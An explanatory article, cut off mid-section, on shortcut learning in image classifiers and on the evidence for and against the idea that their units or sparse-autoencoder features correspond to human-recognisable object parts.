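# Shortcut learning in image classifiers and whether learned features match human object parts

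## What is a shortcut, and what would it mean for a feature to match an object part?

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning system solves its task with a rule that works on ordinary test data but fails when conditions change. The usual example is an image classifier that labels cows correctly on pasture but misses a cow on a beach because it relied on the grass. Such failures are relevant to the common belief that a network must recognise cars by their wheels and windows, the parts a person would point to.

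### Image classifiers

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel, and returns a label from a fixed list. Almost every classifier in current research is a neural network, a stack of layers that each hold many units. A unit multiplies every number from the layer below by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that image. The last layer has one unit per label, and the outputs of those units are the class scores. A final formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the most probable label is the prediction.

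AlexNet, a 2012 network used in much of the early research, has five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. It sorts photographs into 1,000 categories from the ImageNet image collection. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) studied two of its fully connected layers, which have 4,096 units each, in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*.

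The weights begin as random numbers. During training, the network processes labelled images, a loss function measures its error, and gradient descent shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The most common loss for classification is cross-entropy. For one image it equals −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct label, so it is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. This formula has no term for objects, shapes or parts. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), a study of vision models that pick up traces of the camera, explains that training will therefore pick up any feature that helps to lower the error, including one with only an accidental link to the label.

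Most image classifiers are convolutional networks or vision transformers. In a convolutional network, each unit receives input only from a small neighbourhood of the layer below. The network applies the same set of weights, called a filter, across the whole image, so the filter responds to its pattern wherever it occurs. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in a vision transformer. The transformer cuts the image into non-overlapping patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and adds one extra token to collect the result. It then passes all the tokens through attention blocks, where each token can draw on every other token, alternating with blocks that process each token separately. Distant parts of the image can therefore interact from the first layer on, whereas a unit in a convolutional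 network draws on a larger area of the image only in deeper layers.

Two tools for looking inside these networks recur in this literature. A saliency map highlights the regions of an image that most influenced a prediction. It suggests a hypothesis about what the network used but offers no natural way to test it, an objection that *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) raises against one popular version. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a layer's activations to find out whether a property such as "striped" can be decoded from them. A property can be decodable even if the network doesn't use it.

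### Decision rules that pass the test

Most researchers still cite the definition of a shortcut given by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A trained network implements a decision rule, a mapping from images to labels, and Geirhos and colleagues sort these rules by how well they work on training and test images. Most conceivable rules do badly even on the training images and are called non-solutions. An overfitting rule gets the training images right but fails on new images from the same source. Researchers detect overfitting with a same-distribution test ("i.i.d." in the literature), which uses images randomly held back from the same collection as the training images. A shortcut passes that test and fails only on a shifted test ("o.o.d."), whose images differ systematically from the training images. The intended rule, the one people had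 in mind when they set the task, passes both tests.

Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network that has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, the moons appear at the top left or bottom right, and the moons are smaller than the stars. A network could therefore solve the task by judging shape, counting white pixels, or using location. All three rules also work on new images that follow the same pattern, so accuracy on those images can't show which rule a network has learned. They trained a plain network of three fully connected layers, which did very well on similar images. When they broke the link between position and category, it fell to random guessing because it had learned to classify by location.

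The table works out what each rule would do under two different shifts. The memorising rule is added as a simple case of overfitting.

| Rule | Training images | New images, same source | Positions shuffled | Sizes shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorise the training images | works | fails | fails | fails |
| Go by location | works | works | fails | works |
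| Count white pixels | works | works | works | fails |
| Judge by shape | works | works | works | works |

A network that counted white pixels would pass the test that exposed the location rule. Passing one shifted test rules out only the shortcuts that the shift disrupts, so passing is weaker evidence that a network learned the intended rule than failing is that it did not.

A fully connected network can easily learn location here, even though neither "left" nor "top" alone predicts the class. If every pixel in the two star corners has a weight of +1 and every pixel in the two moon corners has a weight of −1, the sign of a single weighted sum separates the classes. Shape has no equally simple rule. In *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version of the article published in The Gradient, the same researchers add that location and shape are both valid solutions under the training set-up, so there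 is no reason to expect the network to prefer the one people prefer. Geirhos and colleagues remark in a footnote that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its filters treat all positions alike, though elsewhere in the article they say more cautiously that convolutions make location harder to use. A convolutional network could presumably still have used the number of white pixels.

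The word "shifted" makes the definition imprecise. No rule survives every possible change to the images, so a rule is a shortcut only relative to some range of changes that it ought to survive. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers on the subject and found that researchers rarely say which range they mean. Whether a given cue holds can depend on whether a "natural" shift means photographs from another city or from another continent. The intended rule is also imprecise, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that it lies in the eye of the beholder. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still reports that the field has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. This causes more trouble with photographs than with the stars and moons, where it causes none because everyone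 agrees what the task was.

### Valid cues that people do not use

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) distinguishes four kinds of feature that a network could use to tell sweaters from shoes. The first kind defines the class, above all the object's shape. The second consists of likely cues that people also use, such as a sweater's pleats or a shoe's laces. The third consists of likely cues that people do not use, such as fine texture structures typical of sweaters. The fourth consists of spurious features, which are peculiar to the collection of images, as when the shoes happen to come in certain colours or the sweaters appear against a certain background.

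Any of these can be a valid cue, meaning that it predicts the label on unseen images from the same source. The spurious ones are valid only because of how someone collected the photographs or what tends to surround the object, and they can fail when those change. The texture of knitted wool, however, is part of the sweater itself, so a network that uses it may do well across countries and cameras. Freiesleben suggests that people neglect this texture probably because other features predict even better and are easier to see from a distance. He also speculates that, for prediction alone, there are probably more useful concepts that people do not use than ones they do, though nothing in the training procedure counts against this.

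Much of the literature blurs this distinction. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists texture, along with background and secondary objects, as a "non-essential" feature whose link to the label is spurious. The disagreement is partly about words, but it obscures two standards that can conflict, whether a correlation generalises and whether a person would use it. Of the 287 papers in Bell and Wang's count, 126 fault a correlation because it does not generalise and 53 because a person would not use it; only 12 rely on the statistician's definition, under which a spurious correlation is a non-causal one. (A paper can appear under several headings.) A rule based on knitted texture is not very human-like but may generalise well. It would become a shortcut if the shifted test consisted of line drawings. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a mismatch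 with people may even be welcome in medicine, where the aim may be to improve on human performance.

### The parts assumption

Freiesleben finds a line of reasoning in wide circulation among machine-learning researchers. Applied to objects and their parts, it goes like this:

1. Networks now perform tasks, such as naming the object in a photograph, that only people could perform before.
2. People perform these tasks with concepts. They take a car to be a thing with wheels and windows.
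3. To perform the same tasks, a network must have developed the same concepts.
4. Those concepts sit in identifiable places inside the network, in particular units, channels or layers.

Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, likewise speaks of a "well-known story" about what successive layers contribute to recognising an image.

The weak point in the argument is the "must" in step 3. It relies on what Geirhos and colleagues call the same strategy assumption, that human-like performance implies a human-like method. They illustrate the problem with an anecdote from an animal laboratory. Rats appeared to find their way through a maze by distinguishing subtle shades of colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were in fact smelling the paint, and they lost the ability when the experimenters controlled for odour. Similarly, the star-and-moon network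 classified correctly without using shape at all. The inference fails in such cases, but its conclusion may still be true of some other network, and Geirhos and colleagues say explicitly that they do not mean to deny neural networks high-level abilities.

A network can use the intended feature without using parts. It could judge cars by their overall outline, pass every reasonable test on shifted data, and contain nothing that corresponds to a wheel. It could also contain a good wheel detector and still rely on the road to recognise cars. Step 4 is a further claim, because a network might spread the concept of a wheel across hundreds of units, none of which represents a wheel by itself. Freiesleben's verdict is mixed on step 3 and sceptical on step 4.

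### Coactivation and functional role

Testing the last two steps requires a definition of what it means for a piece of a network to represent a concept. Freiesleben sets two conditions. The first, coactivation, is that the piece responds when the network receives an instance of the concept. The second, functional role, is that removing or altering the piece removes or alters the concept's effect on the prediction. His main example is the variable *m* in Newton's law of gravity, which represents mass because raising it raises the predicted pull. The piece may be a single unit or a combination of parameters, so the definition does not assume that single units represent concepts.

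Researchers can check coactivation by observation alone, but they need to intervene to test functional role. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists the common interventions: setting an activation to zero, replacing it with its average over many images, or swapping in its value from a different image. Researchers then check whether the output changes.

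A unit can meet the first condition and barely meet the second. Kanda and colleagues scored each unit in AlexNet by a selectivity index, (*R*max − *R*others) / (*R*max + *R*others), where *R*max is the unit's response to the category that activates it most and *R*others is its average response to the other categories. One unit scored 0.96, so its response to its top category was about 49 times its average response to the others. Deleting it lowered the network's total loss by 0.051 percent, a slight improvement. Deleting a much less selective unit, with an index of 0.71, raised the loss by 0.293 percent.

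Total loss is a crude measure of a unit's functional role, though, because a concept should matter only to the predictions that depend on it. Kanda and colleagues therefore looked separately at 597 selective units whose deletion helped overall. Deleting a unit did raise the loss on its own category, but only by a median of roughly 0.0002 percent. They ran these tests on the five best-recognised images of each category, which may have been too easy to show much damage.

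Other units meet both conditions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, deleted a unit that responded to beds from a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms, but overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, because a loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by about 0.06 points. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, they found a unit that responded to wheels, and the three classes that lost the most accuracy when it was removed all have wheels as an important part. That unit comes about as close to the parts assumption as a single unit can. These results also qualify an earlier finding by Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, that "cat neurons" were no more important than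 units with no obvious preference, because that study judged importance by the network's overall performance.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that another feature may compensate for a deleted one under different conditions. A unit may therefore matter even if removing it changes nothing. The paper also notes that forcing a feature on can bypass the computation that would normally produce it.

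More recent work on transformers suggests that responding to something nameable is still different from steering the output. Joseph and colleagues studied individual units in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, which tend to be easier to name. When they forced activations to a new value in the deeper layers, only 10 to 15 percent of either kind shifted the model's output past their threshold. In one layer, 1,322 of 12,000 features did. The rest may do nothing, or may work only in combination with others. Some may also push the output towards something that the researchers' list of 5,000 words didn't name.

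## Why did researchers come to think that networks recognise objects by their parts?

The idea that objects are recognised by their parts began as a theory about people. In *Recognition-by-Components* (1987), the psychologist Irving Biederman proposed that people recognise an object by breaking its image down into simple solid shapes, such as blocks, cylinders and cones, which he called geons. He thought that 36 geons or fewer would be enough, because the same geons can form different objects when arranged differently. For example, a cylinder with a curved handle is a mug if the handle is on its side and a pail if the handle goes across the top.

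Deep networks later seemed to learn a similar scheme on their own. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), Zeiler and Fergus traced strong activations back to the pixels that caused them. They found corners and edges in the second layer of their network, textures in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth. A year later, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton generalised this account in their review *Deep learning*, writing that edges combine into small motifs, motifs into parts of familiar objects, and parts into objects. In *Thread* (2020), a collection of articles on the inner workings of vision models, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues call this kind of account "the original narrative of deep learning".

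The architecture of convolutional networks gives this idea some support, because each filter covers only a small neighbourhood and the network has to build any large pattern out of smaller ones. But the smaller patterns don't have to be ones that people have words for. The network could use half a tyre with a strip of asphalt under it just as well as a wheel, if that helped to lower the error.

### Pictures made to excite a unit

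To check the narrative, researchers had to find out what a unit deep inside a network responds to. Activation maximisation does this by constructing an image that excites the unit as strongly as possible:

1. Choose a unit and start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the image through the trained network and record the unit's activation.
3. Calculate, for every pixel, which small change would raise that activation.
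4. Change all the pixels slightly in those directions.
5. Repeat many times.

The procedure uses the same kind of gradient calculation as training, but it changes the pixels instead of the weights. Researchers usually add a penalty for unnatural-looking images, because the result otherwise tends to look like static.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) did more than any other essay to revive the idea that networks recognise objects by their parts. It combines these pictures with the real photographs that activate a unit most strongly. Olah and colleagues argue that the pictures establish a causal link, because everything in them is there to make the unit respond more strongly. This is true of the link from the image to the unit, but the method does not examine the link from the unit to the predicted label. Freiesleben considers this omission the method's most serious weakness.

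He also doubts that any one picture is representative, because the result depends on the starting noise and on the exact objective, such as whether the procedure maximises the unit's response at one position or across the whole image. Three runs on a single unit, with slightly different starting images and objectives, produced pictures in which people may see cat heads, car fronts and the bodies of bees. The pictures also look strange and ambiguous, so a viewer who expects eyes and wheels will probably find some, and can easily overlook a texture that has no name.

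Olah and colleagues interpret the same unit differently. They call it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, here cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they say it is not responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share. They treat the variety of the pictures as a finding about the unit, while Freiesleben asks how anyone can be sure from such unrepresentative examples that the unit has a meaning at all.

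### The car detector

The best-known example in *Zoom In* comes from InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies ImageNet photographs. One of its middle layers contains a unit that responds to cars. Olah and colleagues looked at the weights leading into this unit to see how the network builds the response. A small grid of weights connects each pair of convolutional units, with one weight for each relative position. A positive weight at the bottom of the grid means that activity of the earlier unit there excites the later one. The weights from a unit for wheels are positive at the bottom, and those from a unit for windows are positive at the top. A third unit, for car bodies, also contributes. The car unit therefore responds most strongly when windows appear above wheels. This is close to Biederman's proposal that people recognise objects by their components and how those components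 are arranged.

This is better evidence than a correlation between a unit and a label, because the weights are what the network computes with. It is also falsifiable, because someone who understands such a circuit should be able to predict what changing its weights will do. The essay describes other circuits of the same kind. In one, the network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two pathways that inhibit each other, then combines them into units that respond to both. The evidence is stronger still for a family of units that respond to curves. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments, including tests with synthetic curves and rotated photographs. They also set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the learned one.

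Not all of this was done for the car unit. The essay relies instead on the weights and on the names of the units that feed into it, and those names come from the pictures and photographs that Freiesleben distrusts. The essay doesn't report how removing the unit affects the network's car labels, or show that other networks build car units in the same way. Its evidence across models, which it calls anecdotal, concerns a couple of simple features such as curves.

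The next layer of InceptionV1 spreads its response to cars over several units that mostly respond to dogs, instead of using a dedicated car unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves units. A layer with *n* units has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are almost at right angles, and each of these can carry a feature with little interference. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, so later layers can usually distinguish the two. Superposition would explain how a network could represent wheels without a wheel unit.

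### Network dissection

Activation maximisation requires a person to judge each picture. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced that judgement with a measurement. They assembled photographs labelled with 1,197 concepts, including 234 kinds of object part. Most of the concepts were marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they recorded the activation at every position in every photograph and found the level that only 0.5 percent of these activations exceeded. They then enlarged the unit's coarse activation map to the size of the photograph and marked the region above that level. Finally, they compared this region with the region labelled as, say, "wheel", using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area in both regions divided by the area in at least one of them.

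Suppose a unit is active on 5,000 pixels across the photographs, 6,000 pixels belong to wheels, and 1,000 pixels are in both groups. The union is 5,000 + 6,000 − 1,000 = 10,000 pixels, so the IoU is 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.10.

Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04. With the areas in the example, an overlap of 424 pixels would be enough, and the unit would be labelled "wheel" even though more than 91 percent of its active region lay outside the wheel. Two unrelated regions of these sizes would overlap by only about 30 pixels, which gives an IoU below 0.003. A score of 0.04 is therefore far above chance, but much too low to justify calling the unit a detector in the ordinary sense.

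The table gives the number of matches in two networks that classify scenes. The AlexNet row counts units that human raters found interpretable (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*). The rows for VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network, count distinct concepts that matched at least one unit (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*).

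| Network and layer | What is counted | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, last convolutional layer (256 units) | units | 114 | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| VGG-16, last convolutional layer (512 units) | concepts | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |
| VGG-16, two layers earlier | concepts | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |

In AlexNet, raters accepted a description for 194 of the 256 units. Of these 194, only 16 (about 8 percent) were for parts, while 44 were for textures and scenes. In VGG-16, the number of units for parts peaks two layers before the end and the number for objects peaks in the last layer, as expected if the network recognises objects by first detecting their parts.

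These networks were trained to recognise places, though, and an object is part of a place. A bed unit in a network that recognises bedrooms is good evidence that the network composes a scene out of things people can name, but weaker evidence that a network composes a car out of wheels. Networks of the same design trained to classify objects had fewer distinct detectors. Parts seem to matter more in networks that generate images. In one layer of a network that draws kitchens, Bau and colleagues found 41 units for parts of objects and 19 for whole objects.

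A unit's label also doesn't show what the unit responded to earlier in training. Zhou and Bau's team followed individual units as the network trained and found that one car detector and one aeroplane detector had both responded to roads earlier.

A further experiment shows that the matches are more than a by-product of comparing many units with many concepts. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a weighted mixture of all the old ones. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, so single units do match nameable concepts better than arbitrary directions do. But the next layer can undo the rotation exactly, which means the rotated network classifies as accurately as the original. Good classification therefore does not require nameable units, which is a further reason to doubt the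 "must" in the argument for the parts assumption.

### What happens when the units are removed

An overlap score measures only coactivation, so the same researchers also removed units to test their functional role. Zhou and colleagues deleted a bed unit and a wheel unit as part of a larger experiment on AlexNet. In the last convolutional layer of the version that recognises places, deleting any one unit changed overall accuracy by less than one point, but for more than half of the units, deletion lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest drop was 50 points, on the waterfall class, after the removal of a unit that responded to waterfalls. With 365 classes, chance alone will produce a few large drops, so Zhou and colleagues also deleted random directions. The largest drops were smaller than those from deleting units.

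They then removed several units at a time. Removing the five most informative units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random sets of units made almost no difference.

In 2020, Bau and colleagues went further by removing units from VGG-16 and testing how well it could still tell ski resorts from all other scenes. The test was balanced, so guessing would score 50 percent. The intact network scored 81.4 percent. Removing the four most important units, which responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered the score to 64.0 percent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5 percent. When the researchers kept only those 20 and removed the other 492, the network still scored 77.7 percent. Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to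 an average of 53.0 percent.

This is probably the strongest evidence that classifiers rely on nameable units. But the researchers chose the 20 units by their effect on the class, not by their labels, so the result shows that a class depends on a few units without showing that it does so because of what their labels name. A snow unit whose active region mostly misses the snow might matter for some other reason. However, units that are important to many classes tend to have higher overlap scores, which makes it more likely that they matter because of what their labels name.

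### The dispute over single units

Dissection did not persuade Freiesleben. He points out that even the best examples in the 2017 paper reach an IoU of only about 0.3, and that only a small fraction of the units in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, exceed 0.04 for any concept. He adds that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, while some match many, up to 37 for "airplane". He puts the average loss to a class from removing a unit at around 8 percent, and expects removing all 37 to do only minor damage to the network's recognition of aeroplanes.

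Defenders can answer some of these criticisms. The 2017 paper reports that the choice of threshold does not affect its main results, since the ranking of networks stays the same. That supports comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show that a unit scoring 0.05 for wheels detects wheels. A better defence is that a concept's size limits its score. Because the active region covers about 0.5 percent of all positions, a concept that fills 5 percent of the pixels can't score much above 0.1 even if the unit is active nowhere else. This doesn't explain low scores for small parts such as wheels. A unit with a modest score can also be a useful detector. One VGG-16 unit had an IoU of only 0.09 for aeroplanes, yet a simple cut-off on its activation separated aeroplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6 percent balanced accuracy, although the network had never been given a label for aeroplanes.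 The 2020 deletions also make Freiesleben's guess about the 37 units look doubtful, since removing 20 well-chosen units out of 512 brought a class close to chance, but nobody in these papers ran the exact test he describes.

Leavitt and Morcos, whose work Freiesleben reports, object to the reliance on intuition. They argue that such research has too few testable hypotheses, and they tried to supply one. They added a term to the loss that either encouraged or discouraged units from responding selectively to particular classes. Discouraging selectivity could improve accuracy, and encouraging it reduced accuracy. So networks don't need selective units to perform well, which agrees with the rotation experiment. The result is only indirect evidence about parts, because a wheel unit that responds to cars, buses and bicycles alike isn't very selective for any one class.

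### Sparse autoencoders

If networks store features in superposition, single units are the wrong place to look for parts. Much of the work since 2024 has therefore turned to sparse autoencoders. For a list of activations *x*, a typical sparse autoencoder computes

*z* = σ(*W*enc(*x* − *b*)) and then *x̂* = *W*dec *z* + *b*,

where the *W*s and *b* are learned numbers and σ is a simple function that sets many entries to zero. Training makes *x̂* resemble *x* while keeping most of *z* at zero. Each entry of *z* is called a feature, and its column in *W*dec is the direction that the feature adds to the activations. There are usually many more features than units, so a concept that the network spreads over several units may get a feature of its own.

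The main evaluations of 2026 don't report how many of these features are parts, and their designs are poorly suited to estimating it. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, begin with human labels, such as the colour or pattern of a bird's belly, and search for features that match each label. This measures how many human concepts the features recover, but not what the other features represent. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, discarded features with more than 20 percent of their activation on the background before drawing their sample of 1,000, so any share of parts found in that sample would overestimate the share in the whole model.

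Researchers usually check a feature's name by looking at the images that activate the feature most. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) made this more systematic by counting how consistently a labelled bird attribute appears among those images. But several properties may occur together in the same images, so this check may not show which one the feature responds to. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also cautions that a coherent set of images may not establish that a feature influences the model's behaviour.

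A stricter check is to use a feature's name to predict its activation on new images. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) cut each image into 16 patches and had one model describe each patch. A language model read the descriptions for five highly activating images, proposed a concept, and then predicted the feature's activation on patches from ten other images. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and image collection, the average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. With shuffled descriptions it was about zero, so the better names do help predict activation. The correlations may be low partly because the descriptions lose visual detail. In a small survey covering two features, "branches" and "water", people's predictions were on average less accurate than the model's.

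Gu and colleagues used a different test, in which a language model had to decide which of two similar images activated a feature more. For photographs of cars, the model was right about 61 percent of the time with a written description of the feature, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With example images of high and low activation, and images showing the effect of changing the feature, it was right 71 to 74 percent of the time. A short verbal description therefore captures only part of what these features respond to.

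Interventions have partly confirmed this view. Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to edit photographs of birds so that one attribute changed, for instance from a plain breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off. Features of trained autoencoders responded in the right direction, while those of untrained ones hardly responded. For the label "striped belly", they explain, one feature may respond to stripes and another to the belly region, and allowing up to three features per label did improve the match. Even so, the features recovered much less than a linear probe could from the same activations. Larger autoencoders were not reliably better. For one common type, the match with the labels kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the response to edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. Presumably, some of the additional matches were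 with features that respond to things that merely accompany the attribute. Because the edits changed the image and not the network, the experiment rigorously tests when a feature is active, but not what the network does with it.

Gu and colleagues changed the network's activations by strengthening or weakening one feature, then used a decoder to turn the altered activations back into an image. Strengthening one feature made a bird's tail feathers whiter, and strengthening another made car headlights taller and brighter. Tail feathers and headlights are recognisable parts, but the changes affected how they looked, not whether they were present. The control was imprecise. The measured activation moved in the intended direction in 64.4 percent of cases for features of individual image patches, and in 87.0 percent for features of the extra token that collects information from the whole image.

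To change a whole-image feature, the researchers first traced it back to the patch features that influence it. This is a rough modern counterpart to the car circuit in *Zoom In*, but the result is much less tidy than that circuit's arrangement of windows above wheels. In one bird example, the most influential patch feature mainly indicated that an object was present, and others concerned colour or shape. The combined method needed around 32 patch features to change the target more selectively than a simple gradient did, and in one case the effect levelled off only at 128. The researchers measured the target feature's response throughout, and did not test whether a classifier would have labelled the bird or the car differently.

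## Which unexpected cues have image classifiers been found to use?

Researchers often call a classifier that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Hans was watching for a small change in posture that people make without noticing when the tapping reaches the right number.

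Pfungst identified the cue that the horse Clever Hans was using only by removing it, because Hans's ordinary performances didn't reveal it. Some findings about classifiers rest on similar experiments, in which researchers removed or added the suspected cue and the prediction changed. Others rest on pictures that suggest the classifier used the cue, though later accounts tend to treat both kinds of evidence alike.

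### Things that accompany the object

Pictures generated from a network can suggest that it has learned an unexpected cue. In *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) used activation maximisation to find out what one of their networks had learned about several classes. They required only that neighbouring pixels in the pictures be correlated, as they are in photographs. The pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells, but with muscular arms holding them. The researchers guessed that the network had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without an arm.

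A rule about neighbouring pixels would not produce an arm by itself, so arms probably raised this network's dumbbell score. The post doesn't report by how much, or how the network classified a dumbbell lying on the floor, which it may have recognised correctly. In *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni (2025) used the same method to look for shortcuts in networks trained on ordinary photographs, but concluded that simple activation maximisation gives too little insight into networks for medical images.

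Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, examined a more troubling cue, the race of the people in the picture. They sorted photographs by how easily small changes could make ResNet-101, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, misclassify them. They altered each image slightly in the direction that most lowered the network's score for the correct class, up to ten times. Images that the network still classified correctly after ten steps counted as prototypes of the class, and images that it got wrong after one step counted as criticisms.

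For the class "basketball", about 78 percent of the prototypes Stock and Cisse inspected showed at least one black person and 44 percent at least one white person. Among the criticisms, the figures were about 20 and 90 percent. The training photographs were nearly balanced, at 53 and 55 percent. Stock and Cisse also searched the internet for pairs of similar photographs that differed mainly in the skin colour of the people. In the pairs they published, the network labelled every picture with a black person "basketball" and gave the matching picture another label. This test is closer to Pfungst's experiment, although they picked the pairs themselves and don't state how many they tried.

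The researchers hypothesize that a classifier can learn this rule from a balanced class because black people appear more often in the basketball photographs than in the rest of ImageNet. Only the difference between classes matters here. If 53 percent of basketball photographs and, say, 5 percent of all others showed a black person, then the presence of a black person would multiply the odds that a photograph belongs to the basketball class by more than ten.

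The ping-pong case, often cited alongside this one, comes from a single remark in the same paper. Stock and Cisse write that the model very often classified pictures of Asian people dressed in red as "ping-pong ball", but they give no numbers and do not establish whether the faces or the red clothes mattered. They also mention that the model often mistook street lamps against a blue sky for traffic lights. Later statistical tests supported both the dumbbell and the ping-pong findings. A classifier can learn a similar cue for any object that people hold up or use in photographs, such as a hand tool or a tench, a fish for which fingers turned out to be useful evidence.

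### Backgrounds

The example of the cow on the beach comes from a figure of three photographs in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). Beery and colleagues ran the photographs through a commercial tagging service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, none of its top five labels was an animal, and for another cow by the water, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". Three photographs can't separate the effect of grass from that of pose, size or light, and the paper uses them only to introduce the problem.

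Camera traps photograph whatever animal sets them off. Each camera stays in place, so its background hardly changes, and each site has its own mixture of species. A network that recognises the site can therefore make a good guess at the animal. Beery and colleagues took 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest and trained a network on ten of the sites. They tested it on photographs taken at those ten sites on other days and at nine sites not used in training. Error on the animal photographs rose from 19 percent at the familiar sites to 41 percent at the new ones. The overall mixture of species was similar in both groups, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

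Cropping the photographs to the animal, which removed most of the background, sharply reduced error, to 8 percent at familiar sites and 20 percent at new ones. The network still made 2.4 times as many errors at the new sites. New sites also differ in lighting, camera type and viewing angle, so the experiment establishes that classifiers transfer badly to new places but not how much of the failure is due to scenery. Researchers still use these photographs to study transfer to new places, as *WildIng* (2026) does in comparing American sites with the African savanna.

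Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the effect of the background by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They grouped the images into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. In one test set, each object's new background came from another image of the same class. In the other, it came from an image of a randomly chosen class. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two copies of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network.

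| Test images | Trained on the nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3 | 96.2 |
| Object on a background from its own class | 89.9 | 82.3 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6 | 76.3 |

Pasting alone lowers accuracy somewhat, because it leaves rough edges and other traces of editing. The fair measure of the background's influence is therefore the drop from the second row to the third, which is 14.3 points for one network and 6.0 for the other. Comparing the first row with the third would overestimate the background's influence on the ImageNet network more than threefold.

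The same caution applies to the paper's often-quoted figure that networks need the background to classify about 35 percent of images correctly. Xiao and colleagues counted every image that a network classified correctly in the original but incorrectly once the object was on a random background, so some of the 35 percent must come from the pasting itself. Other results don't have this weakness. Networks trained on backgrounds alone, with the object removed, reached 40 to 50 percent accuracy, compared with 11 percent for guessing, though some of that accuracy came from the size of the hole where the object had been. For 87.5 percent of objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a network name the background's class instead of the object's.

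More accurate networks were better at classifying images from the background alone, but misleading backgrounds also caused them to make fewer errors. Training on randomly assigned backgrounds nearly removed the dependence on background. Accuracy on background-only images fell to 15 percent, and accuracy on objects against random backgrounds rose by 17.3 points. The networks lost some accuracy on the original photographs, as expected when a valid cue is removed.

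### Marks left by the way people collected the images

An older kind of image classifier, based on Fisher vectors, learned to recognise horses by a copyright notice, though many retellings attribute this to a neural network. Fisher vectors summarise the local patterns in an image as a list of statistics for a simple classifier to sort. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared this system with a deep neural network. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, and both scored well on horses.

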